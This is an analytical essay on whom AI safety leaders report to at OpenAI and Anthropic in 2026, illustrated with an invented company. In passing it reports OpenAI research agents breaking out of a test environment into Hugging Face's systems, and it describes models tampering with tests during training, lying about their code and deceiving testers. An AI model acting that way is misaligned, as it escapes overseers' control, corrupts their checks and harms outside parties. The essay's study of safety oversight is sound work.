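# Where AI safety leaders sit in the company and to whom they report

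## What a reporting line decides, and how outsiders learn of it

In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he had given up direct oversight of its safety and security teams, The Information reported. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that in July the safety teams came under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety.

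Companies that develop advanced AI models employ people to find out whether those models are dangerous and to make them safer. The safety leader is the most senior person whose main job is this work, whatever their title. Their reporting line runs to the superior who sets their goals, judges their work and can remove them. That superior may be the chief executive, the head of research, an executive in charge of product, policy or legal affairs, or the board of directors.

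People disagree about which reporting line is best, but both sides assume that the choice matters. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July change by saying that safety staff inside research take part in decisions about a model from the start. Critics, as TNW summarizes them, reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

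### The terms, in an invented company

Suppose a company called Larkfield has six executives. Ana is chief executive, Ben runs research, Chloe runs product, David is the chief lawyer, Erik runs finance and Farah leads safety. Farah reports to Ben. Ben, Chloe, David and Erik report to Ana, and Ana reports to the board.

Ben approves Farah's salary, staff numbers and spending. She reports to him administratively, which means answering to someone for pay, budget, staffing and daily management. Ana could still keep control of the content of the work. She might approve Farah's testing plan each year and read the findings before Ben can soften them. Farah would then report functionally to Ana, which means answering to someone for the content of the work, such as its plan, findings and independence. Farah also has a dotted line to David, which means that she briefs him once a month but he has little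 or no power over her pay or budget. He can ask her anything and can take what he hears to Ana.

The last term matters most when people quarrel. A common superior is the lowest-ranking person with authority over both sides of a dispute. Who that is at Larkfield depends on where Farah sits:

| Farah reports to | Common superior in a dispute with a research team | Common superior in a dispute with a product team |
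|---|---|---|
| Ben (research) | Ben | Ana |
| Chloe (product) | Ana | Chloe |
| David (legal) | Ana | Ana |
| Ana (chief executive) | Ana | Ana |
| The board | The board | The board |

Ben and Chloe each become the judge in disputes where their own work is at stake. Reporting to the board removes that problem, but the directors then have to decide even a minor dispute over servers if the two sides can't settle it. And if Ben himself wants to skip a test, Farah has to go over his head even though he sets her pay.

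The same reasoning applies to real companies, though it takes some guesswork. When OpenAI broke up its robotics team in late 2026, the research part went to Chen and the applied part to an organization under Greg Brockman, the company's president, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. Brockman reports to Altman. If Chen does too, and a safety team under Chen wants to hold back one of Brockman's products, no one below Altman has authority over both sides.

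### What the superior controls

Ben has power over Farah because he sets her goals, approves her hires, sets her pay and budget, decides which meetings she attends, and can dismiss her. Three tests of any reporting arrangement follow from these powers.

Goals and hires affect agenda-setting, the choice of which safety questions people work on and in what order. If Ben wants Farah's team to spend the spring teaching the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, the study of whether the model deceives its testers waits until summer. Nobody has overruled a safety finding, because the study that might produce one hasn't been done. Hiring affects the agenda more slowly, because a team without a biologist will not get far in studying the risks of biological weapons.

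Who attends meetings affects escalation, which means passing a concern upward until it reaches someone with authority to act on it. If Farah is in the launch meeting, she can state her concern herself. If she isn't there, Ana hears it in Ben's words or not at all. Pay and dismissal also affect whether Farah speaks up. A company can reduce her dependence on Ben with a bypass channel, which carries concerns to senior people or the board without going through the reporter's managers.

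The remaining test is budget protection, which means whether the safety team keeps its money, staff and computing power when somebody else wants them. A budget is ring-fenced if the team's immediate superior cannot move it to other uses without someone else's approval. Without ring-fencing, Ben needs nobody's consent to give Farah's computers to a training project that is running late.

An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. Farah might choose her own questions and have no computers to answer them with.

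### Titles, release decisions and desks

Press reports often conflate a person's title with their reporting line. David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and wrote an essay about its safety culture. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken* gives his title as "Safety Transparency Lead". Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* calls him the company's "former safety lead", although it describes his job as leading the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its models. A reader who saw only the shorter title could easily think he headed all of OpenAI's safety work, and neither title shows whom he reported to.

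Formal authority over a release is also separate from the reporting line. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the final decision on releasing new models, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an item that a user uploaded to the Chinese portal 凤凰网. This is a thin source, but the distinction does not depend on it. A committee can have the power to stop a launch without controlling the safety leader's goals, staff or pay. Ben can have complete power over Farah even if he has no vote on the launch.

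Reporters have confused board committees with teams before. When OpenAI announced a board committee on safety in 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) said that Altman would lead "a new team" with the same charge as the safety team he had dismantled. A team's staff answer to a manager, whereas most members of a board committee have other jobs.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 were more careful to distinguish oversight from reporting. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni address their letter to three bodies that "hold oversight responsibility for safety". When they defend Balesni's conduct, they write that he "checked in with his reporting line", which is a different set of people.

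In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and had assigned biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied it and replied that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). According to TNW, nobody disputes that the work was spread across existing teams.

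So the dispute is largely over whether a team still exists, and both accounts of the arrangement could be accurate. A specialist can sit among the engineers who train a model and report to Jain, while another sits in a room marked "Safety" and reports to the head of product. Where people sit affects what they notice day to day, but the person they report to has the six powers.

### Several safety leaders in one company

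"Safety" covers several jobs. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what people intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Other staff prevent misuse by customers. Still others make sure the company follows its frontier safety framework, its published policy for assessing severe risks from its most capable models and deciding how to handle them.

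These jobs end up in different parts of the company for understandable reasons. Alignment researchers need access to training runs, which the research organization controls. Misuse shows up in customers' accounts, which belong to the product organization, and compliance looks like legal work. The three lines model is another reason to separate some of these jobs. It divides risk work between those who take and own risks, those who monitor and challenge them, and internal auditors who check both.

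At least two people at OpenAI could have been called its safety leader in July 2026, so the answer to whom "the head of safety" reports depends on which one is meant. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that the company still had a Head of Preparedness as well as the departing head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Their roles were not clearly divided, since TNW lists evaluations of dangerous capabilities among Heidecke's duties. After the reorganization, Glaese had authority over both research and safety. Because safety is only part of her job, the safety leader in the strict sense is Jain, who replaced Heidecke on an interim basis.

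### How outsiders find out

AI companies don't usually publish their organization charts. The news site The Information draws up its own and sells access to them. Its chart of OpenAI, last updated on July 16, 2026, covers just over 30 of roughly 4,500 employees. Its chart of Anthropic, dated May 18, covers 64 of around 3,000. Non-subscribers can see the directors and, for Anthropic, the trustees of its independent oversight body, but they must pay to see the reporting lines between managers. The site selects "people with power", so the charts may omit a safety leader who has little.

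These charts go out of date within weeks. The notes to the July chart describe Brockman as spending most of his time writing code. By mid-August he was becoming more involved at every level of the company, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and by November a new corporate affairs director was to report to him, according to UA.News' *Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to join OpenAI*. The May chart lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a trustee at Anthropic, but in September he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. TNW cites a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August.

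A leaked memo is better evidence of the reporting line itself, because it has a date and an author with the authority to set that line. Reporters can also check one another's work. The Information first reported an April 2026 memo on changes among OpenAI's executives, and Axios then reviewed the memo for *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

Often, though, several articles rely on one outlet's account. TNW and Engadget both took the July reorganization from Wired, but they disagree about the source of Chen's remark that it was "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development". TNW says it came from a note to employees, while Engadget says it came from a statement to Wired. The difference matters somewhat because a manager instructing staff and a company addressing the public have different reasons for choosing their words.

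Some secondhand accounts contain errors. The clearest statement that Glaese reports to Chen is in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint. It is consistent with everything else on record, but it is commentary. *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (SiliconSnark, 2026) says that safety passed in March to Mark Chen, "Chief Risk Officer", but Chen is chief research officer. The error places the safety team under an executive whose whole job is risk, which is close to the opposite of placing it under the head of research. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026), an entry with a machine-written summary, presents the end of the Preparedness team as fact, but OpenAI's denial reached the press within two days.

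Company announcements are reliable about titles but vaguer about reporting lines. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) announced wider duties for three executives. In a passage quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*, Chen was to push the frontier "in capability and safety". Yet Altman kept direct oversight of the safety teams for another year, so a remit that mentions safety does not establish who manages the safety staff. OpenAI did not publicly say that its catastrophic-risk work reported to Jain until it wanted to rebut the Financial Times.

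Safety frameworks show outsiders how a company assesses models and decides what to do about them, but they don't cover the safety leader's pay or dismissal. Stock-market filings may add some information. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. An S-1 has to identify directors and executive officers, but it may not include a safety leader below that rank.

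Departing employees know things that an organization chart doesn't show, especially whether anyone listened to them. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a line CBS News used in the headline of *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. In February 2026, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within days of each other, according to Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026).

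But people who leave in protest write more than satisfied employees do, and few of them were senior enough to see the decisions they criticize. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. Robinson complained in 2026 of a culture that fixes problems only after they emerge. Press accounts of his essay do not show whether a different reporting line would have helped.

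This kind of evidence may also be getting scarcer. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni after investigating a leak. The company says that they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not punish them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report.

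In November OpenAI let in assessors from four outside organizations under tight terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the four, may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A critic of the program says in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. The assessors may also learn little about management because their task is to assess models and safeguards.

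Even an accurate, current chart would not show how much influence someone has. In April 2026 Brad Lightcap gave up his post as OpenAI's chief operating officer to run special projects, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reports that he was to answer directly to Altman. A chart would have placed him near the top, but he announced his departure four months later. Balesni held no executive post, but by his own account he spoke with a board member and a senior executive about a proposal to keep AI models' reasoning visible. He lost his job despite that access, which no chart would show.

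## Safety leaders who report to the chief executive

Balesni's access depended on other people's willingness to talk to him. A safety leader who reports to the chief executive has a firmer claim on the time of the most powerful manager in the company. The argument for this arrangement has three premises:

1. The chief executive is the common superior of research and product, so she can settle a dispute between the safety team and either of them.
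2. Anyone who reports to the chief executive sees her regularly and can raise a concern before she decides.
3. The chief executive will use her authority and what she hears to weigh safety against speed.

A safety leader who reports to the chief executive is supposed to have authority and access. Whether she weighs safety against speed depends on who she is and what else she is responsible for.

### Authority over both sides

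At Larkfield, only Ana can both delay Chloe's launch and lend Farah Ben's computers. Altman made a decision of this kind in March 2026, when he told staff that OpenAI would close Sora, its video app. Employees had complained that the app was a drag on the company's computing resources, and closing it cost OpenAI a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, according to The Information. A head of research might have wanted the computers but could not have closed the app, and a head of product would have had little reason to. (Nothing suggests that the computers went to safety work.)

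The main objection also comes from the breadth of the chief executive's authority. Ben has a stake in the model and Chloe in the product, but Ana answers for both, and for revenue and fundraising, so Farah would still report to someone with an interest in the outcome. The problem gets worse before a stock market listing. A chief executive who has promised investors a new model by autumn has much the same reason as Chloe to wish a safety test had come out differently. Fortune (2026) reported that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in April 2026 and that many people expected it to go public late that year.

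Defenders of the arrangement can reply that Ana also answers for lawsuits, relations with regulators and the company's survival. If a model helps somebody build a weapon, Ana suffers the consequences however good Chloe's sales were. Ana has reason to fear both delay and disaster, which makes her a suitable person to weigh one against the other.

A safety leader who reports to the chief executive avoids the bias of a single department but not the bias of the company as a whole. Investors notice a delay within a quarter, whereas a disaster may never happen, and if it does, people outside the company will suffer most of the harm. A chief executive who considers only the company's interests will therefore take more risk than the public would want.

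### Altman's oversight and the March 2026 handover

In 2025, OpenAI's Safety Systems group reported directly to the chief executive, Sam Altman. Thurrott reported that in March Altman was shifting his focus to the technical side of the company. In May he told staff that Fidji Simo would join as CEO of Applications, in charge of the business and operational teams. He would increase his focus on Research, Compute and Safety Systems, which would "continue to report directly to me" (OpenAI, 2025).

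In August 2025 The Verge named the people it expected to report to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A copy of the article on the site techyes lists Brockman, Chen, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the hardware executive Peter Welinder and Heidecke, whom it calls head of safety. Including Simo, six people would report to Altman.

So Heidecke and Chen were to be peers, and if they disagreed, nobody below Altman could settle the matter. There is less evidence about the security teams, which the May message does not mention. Neither document shows how often Heidecke and Altman met or whether Altman read test results himself.

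Altman gave up this oversight ten months after promising to increase his focus on safety. The Information reported that he told staff he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which cites The Information, adds that safety went to Chen and security to Brockman. The article is a weak source and, like SiliconSnark, confuses Chen's job with that of a chief risk officer. Still, its account fits the later record, because Chen defended the July merger of safety and research.

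If the account is correct, Heidecke now reported to Chen, his former peer, and Chen judged disputes between the safety teams and his own researchers. Altman could still overrule Chen, but only if he heard about the dispute.

Something similar soon happened to security, probably not by design. Axios reported that Simo went on medical leave in early April and Brockman took over the product organization. If the security teams then wanted to postpone a launch until they had fixed a vulnerability in the company's systems, the executive who decided was also responsible for the launch.

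Altman said, in effect, that he made the change because he needed the time. He did not claim that safety would be better off under Chen, though Chen himself made that case in July. Altman had complained about a lack of time before, saying in the August 2025 article that he could not run four companies and that it was an open question whether he could run one. When he had to drop something in March, he kept fundraising and data centers and gave up safety and security.

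This supports the objection about revenue and fundraising, though in a milder form than critics might expect. Fundraising took up time in which Altman might have heard about a safety finding, so the objection holds even if he never overruled one to please investors.

A more charitable reading is that a chief executive who has no time for a team does not help it by keeping it, and that a research chief who works with the models every day may give quicker and better answers. Heidecke may have found Chen a more useful boss than Altman. But Heidecke was leaving by July, and the public information about his departure does not show whether this reading is right.

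### Whether a direct line brings access

According to a report in The Information that Fortune relayed, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reported to Simo instead of Altman since August 2025, and Altman left her out of key financial meetings. The finance chief is especially important at a company that is about to sell shares. If she can be left out of such meetings, a safety leader who does not report to the chief executive can also be left out of a launch meeting.

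However, the case is weaker than it looks. Friar's absence from one meeting stood out because she had taken part in an earlier conversation on the same topic. If that conversation also took place after August 2025, her reporting line cannot explain why she was included in the conversation but not the meeting. Altman may have stopped inviting her for other reasons.

Reporting directly to the chief executive also doesn't protect a team from being disbanded. In September 2024 Altman put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new mission alignment team to promote OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity, and had Achiam report directly to him. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist", and by August he had left.

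Achiam was not a safety leader in the strict sense, because he promoted the mission rather than tested models. But the team closed before the March handover, while Altman still oversaw safety himself. Reporting directly to the chief executive may even make a team easier to close, because there is no manager in between to argue for keeping it.

### Anthropic, where the president manages the executives

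Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that his chief of staff was his only direct report (Fore, 2026, *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff*, Fortune). Every other senior leader reports to his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The average chief executive has around ten direct reports, according to a repost of the Fortune article, *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff*.

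If Dario Amodei has only one direct report, his sister does not report to him either. Palazzolo's chart for The Information shows that she reports to the board, and that both of them sit on it.

To see what "reporting to the top" means in such a company, suppose Ana hires a president, Grace, and puts her in charge of everyone except one assistant. Farah now reports to Grace. Grace also has authority over Ben and Chloe, so she can settle any dispute Farah has with them. Ana keeps the higher title and probably gets her way on anything she cares about, but she no longer sets Farah's goals or pay. If Farah thinks Grace has made the wrong decision, she can try to persuade Ana informally or go to the board.

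An Anthropic safety leader who reports to Daniela Amodei therefore has a boss who is not the chief executive but has the authority over research and product that the argument requires. It is less clear which of Anthropic's safety staff report to her. She can't manage every team leader in a company of that size herself. A safety leader who reports to her only through a research executive is in roughly the position Heidecke was in under Chen.

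Because Amodei has so few direct reports, he has more attention to give, but nobody in safety has a fixed claim on it. Suppose that each direct report takes up two hours of a chief executive's week. A chief executive with ten reports spends twenty hours on them, including two on the safety leader if she is among the ten. One with a single report has eighteen more hours available and could spend all of them on safety or none.

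Amodei calls the arrangement "incredibly freeing". In February he said he spent a third of his time, maybe 40%, making sure Anthropic's culture was good (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of that time may well benefit safety. If engineers come to think they should report bad test results promptly, that could do more good than another weekly meeting.

But other demands can take up the freed hours. Amodei cited what he had gone through with the US Department of War as evidence that he works as hard as other bosses. In weeks like those, a chief executive can easily forget a safety leader who has no regular meeting with him.

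A chief executive with few direct reports will probably give safety more attention if they already care about it, and less if they don't. A direct reporting line should matter most when the chief executive is somewhere in between, and would listen to a safety leader they met every week but wouldn't seek her out.

### Whether the chief executive will weigh safety against speed

Altman's public statements on safety have been mixed. In an April 2026 New Yorker article, he said his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", as Tech Brew reported. In August he told TIME that safety was more important than momentum and admitted that OpenAI had made missteps. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) describes OpenAI as having to slow down and fix problems exposed by its race for more powerful AI.

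He may have meant both. Four months and a run of trouble separated the two interviews, and people do change their minds.

However, OpenAI slowed down about five months after Altman gave up direct oversight, so a chief executive can evidently put safety ahead of speed when no safety leader reports to him. Someone who favors direct reporting could answer that Altman was persuaded only by public trouble, and that a safety leader who met with him weekly might have warned him before it started. That is plausible, but there isn't enough public information to show it.

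Some critics have worried that safety work is too close to Altman. In May 2024 OpenAI moved the researchers of the "superalignment" team that Leike had helped lead into its broader research arm. Holmes wrote in The Information that critics had good reason to be skeptical, partly because the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman. By 2026 critics were objecting that safety had ended up under research. These complaints are compatible, because a person who doubts that Altman will weigh safety properly has no reason to want the safety leader to report to him or to feel reassured when he moves her under one of his subordinates.

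The case for having safety leaders report to the chief executive rests on her authority over everyone in the company, but that authority helps safety only if she wants it to. If she doesn't, having them report to the head of research or the chief lawyer instead won't solve the problem, since both report to her as well. Reporting to the chief executive also works only as long as she finds time for it.

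### Whether any developer has this arrangement in late 2026

News coverage does not seem to include any AI developer whose safety leader reports to the chief executive as of late 2026. OpenAI had the clearest example, but that arrangement ended in March. Anthropic's executives report to its president. A smaller developer may well have an unreported arrangement of this kind, since nearly everyone in a company of twenty people reports to the chief executive.

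Large companies have a reason to stop having safety leaders report to the chief executive. As a company grows, its chief executive hands teams over to other executives and has no financial reason to keep the safety team, which brings in no revenue.

OpenAI may also be moving toward Anthropic's division of labor. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* calls Altman the company's most public face and says Brockman gained enormous power as other senior leaders left. If Brockman came to manage both research and product, a safety leader who wanted a boss with authority over both would do better to report to him than to Altman.

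### The effect on the safety agenda

A chief executive who manages the safety leader sets that leader's goals and tends to ask about the issues she hears about herself. If Ana, the chief executive, hears about next month's launch, a letter from a senator and an embarrassing newspaper story, then Farah, the safety leader, and her team will spend a good deal of time on these. Slow technical work, which Ana cannot easily judge and does not think to ask for, is more likely to wait.

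In return, Farah can take up questions that neither Ben nor Chloe would assign to her, such as whether the company should train its next model at all, or whether it should withdraw a product that sells well. Ana may not like these questions either, but she is the only manager at Larkfield who could act on them whatever the answer.

The chief executive's idea of safety also matters. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A safety leader who took her goals from him might find it easier to get approval for work on misuse of the company's products than for a study of whether a future model would deceive its makers. A head of research who finds deception scientifically interesting might approve that study sooner.

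Outsiders cannot easily tell what happened to OpenAI's agenda after March. Axios reports that, besides Heidecke and Achiam, the company lost Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. The disputed breakup of the Preparedness team took place in July, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

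These changes must have affected what the remaining staff could work on, but the end of Altman's oversight may not have caused them. Executives were leaving other parts of OpenAI in the same months, and the merger of safety with research came between the end of his oversight and these changes.

A busy chief executive may leave the agenda almost entirely to the safety leader. If Ana approves Farah's yearly plan in ten minutes and doesn't look at it again, Farah can study what she likes, but she has to get Ana's attention when she needs access to one of Ben's training runs.

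## Safety leaders who report to the head of research

If Farah reported to Ben, she could get into a training run by asking her own boss. That is the practical appeal of what Chen calls integration. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Safety work changes a model most before and during its training.
2. People inside the research organization see a model earlier than people outside it.
3. A head of research will act on what they find.

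Critics can accept that safety work should start early, but they doubt that Ben will act on a finding that slows him down, because Ana also expects him to make the models more capable.

### OpenAI's merger of July 2026

Glaese, already a vice president of research and the leader of OpenAI's alignment work, took over the company's safety teams in July 2026. Jain, who replaced Heidecke as interim head of safety systems, reports to her. Chen announced the change in a memo seen by Zeff, who first reported the story for Wired.

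Chen gave staff and the press somewhat different reasons. He wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence", which had made release cycles much shorter, and that the company faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. He told Wired that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

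The memo's argument is about scheduling. Suppose Ben's researchers used to finish a model every six months and now finish one every six weeks. Each time, Farah's testers need the model for two weeks, plus computers and someone to explain what has changed since the last version. If two managers have to agree on the dates, they now negotiate eight or nine times a year instead of twice. One manager over both teams can set the dates herself, and she can also cut the testers' time from two weeks to one.

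A hostile newsletter essay, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, objects that Chen blamed speed for the problem but did not change the pace. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6, and one of its own safety researchers, Micah Carroll, had publicly warned that the model could behave in "concerning" misaligned ways when writing code. According to the essay, OpenAI responded by moving safety further from the people who set the pace of releases.

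The head of safety systems reported to Altman in 2025, but since July 2026 both Glaese and Chen have stood between them on the organization chart. How much this matters in practice depends on who sets the pace of releases. If new models come out whenever training finishes, Chen has a large say in the schedule, and the safety teams are now close to him. But Brockman runs the product teams and also took on sales strategy in the week of the merger, so a dispute with him over a launch would probably still go to Altman.

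The merger changed less than the headlines suggested. Altman had handed over the safety teams in March, apparently to Chen, whose 2025 role already combined capability and safety. When OpenAI announced that role, it also said he would "tightly integrate research and product development" so that discoveries became products sooner. In July, OpenAI added a manager between Chen and the safety teams.

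Glaese can now settle disputes between Jain's evaluators and the alignment researchers. Disputes with researchers outside Glaese's teams, who may include those training the largest models, still go to Chen.

### Work that has to happen during training

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text that people have selected. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If the software gives points for passing a set of tests, and the model passes by altering the tests, training makes such tampering more likely.

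A safety researcher who notices the model's habit in the second week of training can change the scoring. If the researcher first sees the model a month before launch, they can add a filter, limit who may use the model or ask for a delay, but the habit stays unless the company trains the model again.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is good evidence for starting safety work early. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the model behind the attack was one of several research models that began reinforcement learning in May and June, and OpenAI did not intend to release any of them. A safety check before launch therefore could not have caught it. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* therefore includes alignment work during pretraining and reinforcement learning.

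Another finding in the same report fits less well with the case for integration. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it already used in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied them to its own experiments. At Larkfield, applying them would mean watching and sometimes interrupting Ben's staff, and a safety leader under Ben would need his permission to do that. OpenAI's safety teams had apparently been under Chen for about four months when the attack happened. That is too short a time to blame the arrangement for the gap, but the teams' closeness to research did not prevent it.

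Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that OpenAI's method of releasing models and repairing their guardrails afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". His criticism also supports starting safety work earlier, but it doesn't settle who should manage that work, because a company can start early under any reporting line.

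Some important decisions come after training. According to *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* in Tom's Guide, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability, so it moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments and considered limiting who could use the model's strongest capabilities. These decisions are about security and customers, and a head of research has no special competence in either.

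### Early access without the reporting line

A safety researcher who works under the head of research hears things that are never written down. She attends the meeting where research staff plan the next training run, and she might hear at lunch that the model has started behaving oddly when it runs short of time. If she worked in the legal department, she might hear this weeks later or never.

A company can give people access to its models without giving the head of research power over their pay. In November 2026, for example, assessors from four outside organizations came to OpenAI. Depending on the evaluation, they can get unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to terms that thezvi quotes. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. One of the claims it will check is that training did not give models an incentive to work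 covertly against their developers. If outsiders can study that, so can employees who report to the chief executive or the board.

The outsiders' access is still much narrower than an employee's. HeadTopics reports that if staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others. A written right of access covers only what its drafters thought to include, so it misses informal exchanges such as a remark at lunch.

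Farah could get most of both by seating her staff among Ben's researchers while she reports to Ana. Her staff would hear what his researchers hear, and Ben would not set their pay. But researchers may talk less freely beside colleagues who answer to someone else, so some of the early access does depend on the reporting line, though probably less than supporters of integration assume.

### Whether the head of research will act

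Ben has his own reasons to fix many safety problems. A coding model that lies about whether its program works is a bad product as well as an untrustworthy one. Ben also understands the evidence faster than a lawyer would, and he can order a change to the training run the same afternoon.

The trouble starts when a fix would hurt Ben's own results. Suppose a two-week test has a 10% chance of uncovering a serious flaw. Larkfield would lose 1 point from the delay, all of which would show up in Ben's annual review, and 30 points if the flaw went unfound. The company should run the test, because it saves 3 points on average and loses only 1. But much of the blame for a disaster would fall on Ana and on Chloe, whose customers would suffer. If only a fifth of it fell on Ben, the test would save him 0.6 points on average and lose him 1. He skips it, and he may sincerely believe that it wasn't needed.

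Ana can change this by judging Ben differently. If she held him responsible for two fifths of the damage, the test would save him 1.2 points on average, and he would run it. So the arrangement can still work, but that depends on how the chief executive judges the head of research. How Altman weighs safety against capability when he reviews Chen's work is not public, and a chief executive can notice a faster model much more easily than a disaster that didn't happen.

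Glaese may face the same conflict one level down. *Lessons from Mia Glaese*, a profile on a personal website, describes her teams as working on alignment, capability evaluations and human data, the material that people produce for training and testing. Summify's *Mia Glaese*, a thin source, adds Codex, OpenAI's coding product. If that is right and still current, she is responsible for both a product's progress and tests that could delay it. But Chen gave the safety teams to the head of alignment when he could have chosen someone who had only worked on capability.

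The conflict is sharpest over training methods that make a model more capable but harder to understand. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* discusses a report in The Information that OpenAI used such a method for Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Obsolete is a newsletter whose author wants to stop the race to build such systems. It is unclear who approved the method or whether OpenAI's safety teams objected. If they did, they had to take the objection to an executive who was also responsible for making Astra more capable.

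There is better evidence of how OpenAI's executives responded to a warning that threatened a release date. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and according to the employees, the company added no protections.

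It is unclear whether Chen was one of those executives. Employees told the reporters that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. The emails are therefore better evidence about executives with a deadline than about heads of research in particular. But a head of research has deadlines too, so the emails still seem to weaken the premise that he will act on a warning.

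### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The disputed change to the Preparedness team came at the end of July, less than a month after the merger. The Financial Times says OpenAI disbanded the team, while OpenAI says it still exists and that the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks report to Jain.

Nobody appears to have lost a job, according to TNW. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that the only change to the team is that Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness. He remains at OpenAI and now focuses on self-improving AI systems, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

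Even on the version most favorable to OpenAI, the team lost the person whose whole job was to lead it. Altman had hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February, and The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* quotes Altman's promise that Scandinaro would "lead our efforts to prepare for and mitigate these severe risks". Scandinaro held the post for about six months. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that an earlier leader of the work had also left the role suddenly.

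Dividing the work by subject has advantages. You need a biologist to judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and the biologist will do better work under a manager who understands biology. Each subject leader can also get to know the researchers who train the model in that field.

The specialists cannot easily compare their subjects. If Jain can afford ten more testers, the leaders for biology and for cybersecurity will each make a good case for all ten, and neither knows enough about the other's field to judge. Their standards may also diverge, so that "high risk" means something stricter in one field than in the other.

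Some dangers also come from a combination of abilities. Suppose Larkfield's cyber leader finds that a model can break into badly protected computers, but only when a person directs it step by step. Its self-improvement leader finds that the model can direct copies of itself through long, harmless projects. Each finding is mildly reassuring by itself, but a person who reads both will realize that the model may be able to run a hacking campaign without human direction.

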